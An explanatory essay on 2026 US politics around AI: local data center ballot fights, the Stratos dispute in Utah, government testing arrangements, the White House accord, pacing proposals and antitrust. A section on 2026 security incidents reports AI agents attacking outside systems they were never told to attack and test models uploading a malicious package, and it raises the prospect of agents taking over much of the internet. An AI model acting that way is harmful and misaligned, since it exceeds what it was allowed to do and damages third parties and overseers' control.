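Opposition to data centers is widespread, though the share opposed depends on whether a survey offers a neutral answer. In the Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. Quinnipiac found 65 percent opposed and 24 percent in favor among 1,397 adults in March. Among those who took a side, opponents made up 70 percent in the first survey and 73 percent in the second.

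Quinnipiac asked about an "AI data center", while Annenberg's summary refers only to new data centers. The similar results suggest that the word "AI" adds little to the opposition. However, Annenberg also asked about AI in its survey, so respondents may have had AI in mind anyway.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

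Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Piqua and four other communities banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community decided to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, so officials could still approve a project there.

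Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development and that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. The 77 percent doesn't represent the country as a whole, because people are most likely to organize a vote where they already dislike a project. Unlike a poll, though, these results show that opponents turn out to vote.

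### The Stratos project in Utah

Much of the anger over Stratos, the campus the investor Kevin O'Leary planned in Box Elder County, came from how officials approved it. On April 24, 2026, the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body that promotes projects with a military element, approved special zoning incentives. On May 4 the county commissioners voted to let the project proceed. They had discussed it at two meetings before the public knew, according to FOX 13 News' *Poll shows 7 of 10 Box Elder County voters oppose Stratos project*.

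KSL's *New poll shows Utahns have soured on Box Elder data center* reports that the completed data center campus would have used more than 7.5 gigawatts, about twice Utah's peak electricity consumption. Officials exempted it from all property tax. In return, the developers offered the county $16 million upfront to help pay for services, and promised 2,000 jobs and tax revenue from energy.

By mid-May, 53 percent of Utah voters opposed Stratos and 30 percent supported it. About 85 percent of Democrats, 62 percent of independents and 36 percent of Republicans opposed it. Rural voters opposed it 53 to 22 percent, while urban voters favored it 52 to 42. In a later poll for the advocacy group Stewardship Utah, 71 percent of the county's registered voters were opposed, and nearly 75 percent disapproved of how the commissioners handled the approval.

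Residents tried to force a referendum, but the county refused their petition. They sued, and the case depended partly on whether the commissioners' decisions were "administrative" (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*). Utah voters can overturn legislative decisions by referendum, but not administrative ones. Alliance for a Better Utah, the nonprofit that O'Leary had accused of being a Chinese "cell", filed a separate lawsuit with five anonymous residents (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*).

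Politicians began to retreat. On June 1 Stuart Adams, the Republican president of the Utah Senate, demanded a 75 percent cut in the project's area. O'Leary agreed within three days, according to the Utah Senate's *O'Leary Concedes to President Adams' Demands* (2026). Adams still lost the Republican primary later that month, as did two of the three county commissioners. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) quotes a political scientist who considered Stratos decisive in a race that was already competitive. Axios (2026) cautioned that results across the state were more mixed.

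The table compares the plan reported in May, the smaller area O'Leary accepted in June, and the plan the developers described to KSL in October (*Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*).

| | Plan in May | Later plan |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 40,000 acres | About 10,000 acres |
| Water when complete | 619 million gallons a year | Under 330 million gallons a year |
| Power in the first phase | 1 gigawatt | 1.5 gigawatts |
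| Power when complete | More than 7.5 gigawatts | Up to 9 gigawatts |

The project shrank in the ways that residents and environmental groups had complained about most, but its computing capacity did not shrink. The later power figures show that O'Leary could give up three-quarters of the land without giving up any chips. They don't prove that the developers planned more computing, because they are for generation and may include a reserve.

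On December 2 the commissioners banned data centers that need 10 megawatts or more in the parts of the county outside its towns. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that Stratos is exempt and can still go ahead. At 7.5 gigawatts, it would be at least 750 times the size of any data center the law allows. Lee Perry, one of the defeated commissioners, said he wished the county had passed such a law years ago.

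### Separating bills and water from distrust

Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local AI data center to choose one or more of three reasons for their opposition. Seventy-two percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Distrust of AI companies wasn't on the list, so the poll didn't measure how much it mattered. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers.

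Many opponents have nothing against AI itself. In the May survey of Utah voters, 38 percent felt positive about AI and 37 percent felt negative, according to Deseret News (2026). Since 53 percent opposed Stratos, at least 16 percent of voters opposed it without feeling negative about AI. Sixty-nine percent said new data centers in general cost Utah more in water and energy than they bring in jobs and taxes, so at least 32 percent held that view without feeling negative about AI.

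The Utah dispute was about how the project was approved, as well as its water and energy use. Brady Young, formerly the state's lead AI policy analyst, told the Deseret News that the public becomes distrustful when wealthy people use a little-known government body to approve such a project. Governor Spencer Cox, who supported building AI capacity, conceded that "The process wasn't great". Much of this distrust was aimed at Utah officials and at O'Leary, who doesn't run an AI company, so opponents of Stratos weren't necessarily critics of OpenAI or Anthropic.

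If people object only to a project's drawbacks, concessions should win some of them over. O'Leary accepted Adams's demands on June 4, but Deseret News' *Is AI the political death star* (2026) reports that opposition in Utah rose to 60 percent just before the June primary. Voters may not have believed O'Leary's promises. But the concessions also didn't reduce the electricity the campus would need, and some voters may only have learned about the project in June.

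Commentators disagree about how deep the opposition goes. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats disputes over land as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI. The columnist Tressie Cottom, whose argument Low (2026) reproduces, thinks people come to a meeting because of the local nuisance and stay involved because they are angry about political corruption and corporate misconduct. Both explanations could hold for committed activists but not for most voters.

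A survey experiment could better separate the motives. It could describe the same building to everyone but randomly vary whether an AI company or a hospital system owns it, and whether the owner pays for all the new power lines. If ownership had little effect on opposition but paying for the power lines reduced it a lot, companies could overcome much of the opposition with money.

### What local bans do to AI development

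People who want AI development to slow down might expect local bans to help, since companies can't train larger models without more data centers. The effect on total computing capacity is likely to be much smaller than the amount of construction that towns reject. Three quantities determine it:

lost capacity = capacity rejected × share that developers would have built × share that doesn't move elsewhere

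Suppose towns reject 10 gigawatts of proposed data centers. If developers would have built only 40 percent of that capacity, and three-quarters of what they would have built moves to another site, the country loses 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1 gigawatt. These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect the share that would have been built to be low. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that local campaigns seem to succeed most often against speculative projects that probably wouldn't have gone ahead anyway.

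Well-funded developers can also use lawsuits to overcome a town's opposition. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 residents, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township accepted a settlement that let them build. Other developers can look elsewhere. In May, 69 jurisdictions had moratoriums and another 78 were considering them, but the United States has more than 3,000 counties. About 700 large data centers were under construction at the time.

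Local bans on data centers would matter more if companies were short of suitable sites. A company that loses one building can install the same chips in another if chips are the scarcest resource, but if electricity is scarcer, the chips may sit unused until a new site is ready, which slows training. Few places can supply a gigawatt quickly, so stopping one very large campus could have more effect than banning dozens of small ones.

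Developers could also move abroad. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced a large campus in Abu Dhabi. American export rules would partly determine how many chips developers could take with them. A national moratorium on data centers, such as the one proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would keep developers from moving within the country but give them more reason to leave it. Without matching limits on chip exports, some computing capacity would move to countries where American inspectors have less access.

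A shortage of data centers doesn't necessarily make AI safer. A company with too little computing capacity has to divide it among training, customers and safety research, and it might cut the safety research first. Data center bans could also increase the largest companies' share of the remaining capacity if the richest developers usually win their disputes while smaller ones give up. The bans mostly apply to buildings of a certain size, regardless of their use, so they can block a data center for streaming video as well as one for training frontier models.

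The campaigns might help AI safety more by creating support for national rules. They have taught many people how to organize, and the defeat of politicians like Adams gives other politicians a reason to listen. Cottom reports that more than half of Americans support a national ban on data centers. But people who support that ban won't necessarily support safety tests, because a resident who wins lower bills and a quieter cooling system may have no further complaint about the company.

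Utah's experience partly supports both possibilities. The dispute made data centers an issue in primaries, and Box Elder County ended up with a permanent law. But by October the public debate had largely died down, while Stratos continued. The county's law also covers only land, water and power, and does not regulate what the computers may do.

### Whether the fight misses the larger target

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, sympathize with opponents of data centers but think they should concentrate instead on a greater danger, the technology companies' growing economic and political power. American companies were spending about $750 billion on data centers in 2026, but the market for business software alone is about twice that size, and the companies hope to take over the work of entire industries. They could lose many local disputes and still succeed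 if voters pay less attention to that larger plan.

Schneier and Sanders also doubt that data centers will remain so important. Developers are making models smaller, and some already run on personal computers and phones. If that continues, towns may win a long fight against data centers that companies no longer need. Schneier and Sanders recommend state regulation of AI, a tax on AI computing, limits on corporate money in politics and publicly controlled alternatives to commercial AI.

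Supporters of moratoriums argue that opposing data centers is how ordinary people can gain any power over AI. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage for forcing democratic control. An opinion article in The Guardian (2026) also argues for blocking construction until the public has a say and safety rules are stronger. *It's Time to Topple the AI Oligarchy* (Kampf-Lassin, 2026) presents the campaign against data centers as part of the fight against a billionaire elite, not a distraction from it.

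The disagreement depends partly on whether political attention is limited. A resident with one evening a month for politics may spend it at a zoning hearing instead of campaigning for AI regulation. But many of these residents might otherwise have done nothing about AI, and a dispute near home could introduce them to the subject. Schneier and Sanders offer no evidence that the companies' larger ambitions would get more scrutiny if the local campaigns stopped.

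The argument about leverage also has a weakness, because a town can bargain for cheaper electricity but can't control whether a model is safe. In Saline Township, officials couldn't even keep the data center out. A state has much more leverage because it controls large tax breaks and can pass safety laws. Utah exempted Stratos from property tax in return for money and jobs. A legislature could instead offer such an exemption only to companies that accept independent safety tests, which would turn anger about a local data center into pressure over the safety of the models it runs.

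## Partnerships with government and agreements to slow down

When a state offers an AI company a tax break in exchange for safety tests, it makes a deal between two parties that many voters already distrust. As partners, the state and the company have less reason to expose each other's mistakes than they would under a licensing law. With licensing, people who distrust the company can at least hope the regulator will catch its violations, and those who distrust the regulator can hope a company will challenge it in court.

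Partnerships are also easier to arrange in private than laws. Congress has to debate a bill before passing it, but a president and six executives can agree on a document in one private meeting. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect private data for decades, according to VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Experts thought the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. Soon afterward, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). Some secrecy is justified here, because publishing the details could help attackers. But the request also gave a real example to people who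 already believed that officials and AI companies deal with each other in secret.

The Trump administration reached several agreements with AI companies in 2026, while Congress passed no licensing law. An agreement needs only the consent of the people who sign it, so a distrustful public can't easily block one. But the public can refuse to believe the results, especially if outsiders can't check them.

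### Testing models together

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The institute could test a model and suggest fixes, but it couldn't delay a release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published findings on a Claude model and OpenAI's o1. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the testing continued.

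In tests in 2025, the center's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company got free expert help and the government learned what a new product could do, without either needing the public's trust.

The public now learns less from the US center for AI safety than it did in 2024. By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On August 3, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, the White House said it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details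 under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not release the document, say how it would measure those abilities or announce when testing would start. The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials may have good reasons to hide the test questions, since a company could train a model to pass them, but those reasons don't apply to the start date.

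The center has also lost some of its independence. Around April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by November officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump wants the government to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

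A White House official cited coordination problems, and several agencies do have an interest in models that can hack. But Trump promised in September that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. If testers who answer to his staff declare a model safe, Democrats in particular have little reason to believe them and can't read the research themselves.

### Who decides whether a model is safe

In June 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, its partner, led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it had to shut both models down, as Stan reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut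 down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic obeyed but called the order disproportionate. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop all releases of frontier models. The following Monday it met Commerce Department officials amid accusations of "recklessness", according to Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026). Voluntary testing agreements work only while both partners accept the results, but the two sides disagreed about how serious one security flaw was and had no agreed way to settle the question.

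Verasight asked Americans about the dispute on June 18 and 19, while the models were still offline. Thirty percent trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14 percent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation. Among those with an opinion, the government led by about two to one, even though most Americans doubt its ability to regulate AI. People who distrust both partners evidently don't distrust them equally. But neither the officials who issued the order nor Anthropic could claim majority support for their judgment.

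### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the findings. According to the one-page text, it might also make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

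The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the deadlines below (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
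| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These promises are more specific than September's, and a journalist can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline, and each company will hire its own, much as the factories in Gujarat once did. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

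The accord seems to have demanded little of its signers. Mark Zuckerberg, who had resisted a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang, who had dismissed AI's risks as overblown, both signed it. They could do so easily because it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research center, said that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risk.

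Public distrust probably helped bring about the accord. The White House meeting came after weeks of alarming news, and NPR described it as an attempt to address Americans' fears. But Trump's opposition to regulation better explains why the promises stayed voluntary. He saw AI as a race with China that would have one winner, and most voters would have accepted much stricter terms.

### Loan guarantees and public ownership

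By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over the next eight years, many times its annual revenue. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help finance the spending. She mentioned a federal "backstop", or guarantee.

When the government guarantees a company's loan, taxpayers repay it if the company can't, so lenders charge less interest. If a guarantee cut the rate on $100 billion of debt from 9 to 6 percent, the company would save $3 billion a year, and taxpayers could lose up to $100 billion. The company's owners would keep the profits if the investment succeeded.

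Friar withdrew the remark within hours, saying that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused her point. The next day Sacks, then a White House official, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, arguing that if one leading company failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. But a letter soon attracted attention in which OpenAI had asked the White House in late October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and had suggested loans and guarantees for manufacturers that supply the industry. Altman's distinction between helping OpenAI and helping American manufacturing was real, but OpenAI would have benefited from both.

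The idea of a guarantee failed before Congress or the public could vote on it. Distrust of AI companies was only one reason. Many Americans have disliked bailouts of any industry since the 2008 financial crisis, and OpenAI's rivals did not want to compete against a company with government support.

Public ownership would give taxpayers a share of the gains as well as the risks. Altman proposed a version in 2021, in which large companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5 percent of their value in shares, which a national fund would hold for every adult. The Trump administration took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, so it doesn't oppose public stakes on principle. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in 2026 with a bill to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

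About two-thirds of Americans supported that transfer in Verasight's June survey. This is surprising because most Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. People may have been thinking more about money than control. A voter who expects AI to take jobs and enrich a few owners has reason to want a share. A public fund also sounds less like a government agency than a regulator does.

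Owning shares would give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A half stake would be worth $700 billion, or roughly $2,600 for each American adult. If regulators then blocked a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10 percent, the fund would lose $70 billion. Officials would be both promoting and regulating the industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Putting nonvoting shares in a fund that regulators don't control would reduce the conflict, but every citizen would still have a financial interest in fast growth.

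Sanders's bill stalled for reasons that had little to do with public distrust. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. The companies' owners stood to lose half their property and could argue in court that the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes.

### The security incidents of 2026

The case for slowing AI down grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when AI agents began attacking computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei writes that in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves so that the rest of the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

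Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models.

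These incidents gave people new reasons to doubt the companies' competence. The companies' motives also came into question on September 29, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, the story appeared while Altman was on stage presenting more independent AI products.

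The incidents also make it harder to argue that companies exaggerate the danger for profit. A company is unlikely to win customers by admitting that its product attacked strangers, and the victims could confirm what had happened. The admissions are better evidence of a problem than an essay is, though they don't show that Amodei's forecast is right.

### The July letter and the September plan

On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted governments to have that option later, as Stan explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic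 endorsed the letter, and its signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. People at Meta disagreed about pacing, since Zhao signed the letter and Zuckerberg later resisted a slowdown.

Six weeks later, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development around the start of the summer, and because the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He argued that in 2026 an extra year or two would give researchers time to study dangerous behavior in real systems and learn to prevent it.

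His three-step plan put evaluators inside each company first, before common limits and any international agreement, because companies that distrust one another can't keep an agreement they can't check. As an invented example, suppose slowing down would leave a company 10 units better off than racing if its main rival also slowed, because both would face less risk of disaster, but 30 units worse off if the rival kept racing. The company should then slow down only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 75 percent. If evaluators could expose a cheating rival quickly, the company could start racing again before it lost much. If that reduced the possible loss to 5 units, a chance above 33 percent would be enough. Inspection can therefore make cooperation possible without making anyone more trusting.

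Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly endorsed the general direction, which committed them to little because none of them had accepted a particular limit. Olson reports that stock markets around the world still dipped the following Monday as investors considered what a slowdown would do to the economy.

### Who would set the pace

Dave Karpf objected that Amodei wanted the industry to set its own limits. He argued that evaluators without government authority would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before both companies collapsed. Karpf cited SE Gyges, who noted that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR, the evaluation group it had suggested. He also cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

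Karpf was right that Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement whenever it became inconvenient. But he overstated how much Amodei relied on self-regulation, since the September essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators too. Karpf's argument also supports putting the slowdown into law rather than rejecting it.

Investors objected instead that a slowdown could freeze the leading companies' advantage. Amodei gave them some grounds for this when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cap on ability would answer the objection better than a limit on the rate of improvement. Suppose the best company's models score 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's score 80. If each may improve by only 10 points a year, the rival will still be 20 points behind in three years. If neither may go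 above 110 until it proves its safeguards, the rival can catch up while the leader waits.

Antitrust law was another obstacle. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

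American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition, but they may hold the same opinion. The subscribers would have to show that the companies had agreed, and several public endorsements of an essay are weak evidence of that. A real agreement to limit AI models would be riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies could probably share safety standards more easily than they could agree to delay their products. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

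The lawsuit turned distrust of the companies into a legal risk. It gave cautious lawyers a reason to keep executives from negotiating limits with one another and made unilateral steps more attractive.

### The November proposals

On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and it would let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model. He wrote that only a legal requirement would get every company to comply, which answers much of Karpf's objection.

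Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to prove its safeguards before it passed each limit. It is difficult to measure ability in a way that distrustful rivals will accept. Pachocki suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could keep its score low and still build a more dangerous system.

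Sacks again called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, but businesses with many small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

By early December, companies had adopted several of the measures they could take alone. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had halted the rollout of a model in September over safety concerns. The United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no common limits and no new law, and Trump had said of working with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

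Most voters already wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. In October, campaigners launched Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). But the slowdown stalled, mainly because the president opposed it, China might not join, and each company feared falling behind. Public distrust also gave the plan's opponents a respectable argument against it and made the companies poor advocates for it.

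### Whether costly steps made the companies more believable

Amodei also announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. These steps are more convincing than another essay because they slowed Anthropic down while its rivals were free to continue.

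Anthropic may not have given up very much. It continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Four days after the announcement, Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above the price at which it first sold them in November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Many things affect a share price, but a ruinous loss would probably have shown up in it.

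Karpf had proposed a harder test in September, writing that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, while OpenAI postponed its own until it could "make confident safety decisions". By Karpf's standard, Altman, whose sincerity he doubts, made the greater sacrifice. However, Basu reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which made waiting much easier.

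The delay also couldn't address the objections of the companies' main critics, who weren't disputing Amodei's sincerity. Karpf had accepted that Amodei was sincere but wanted the government to be in charge. Sacks had objected in November that the rules would hurt small businesses, which could be true however worried Amodei was. Anthropic's sacrifice was more likely to persuade people who thought the warnings were a marketing trick, but many of them may never have heard about it, since most Americans didn't know who Amodei was.

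There appears to be no published poll on whether the delay changed anyone's mind. Earlier surveys give little sign that a reputation for caution helps. Common Dreams (2026) reports that in a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, more than two-thirds did not trust Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly, and the same was true of Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and three other executives. In August, Amodei described the industry's unpopularity as "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that had built up over decades. He doubted that any publicity campaign could end it, but thought that "actually curing cancer" might.
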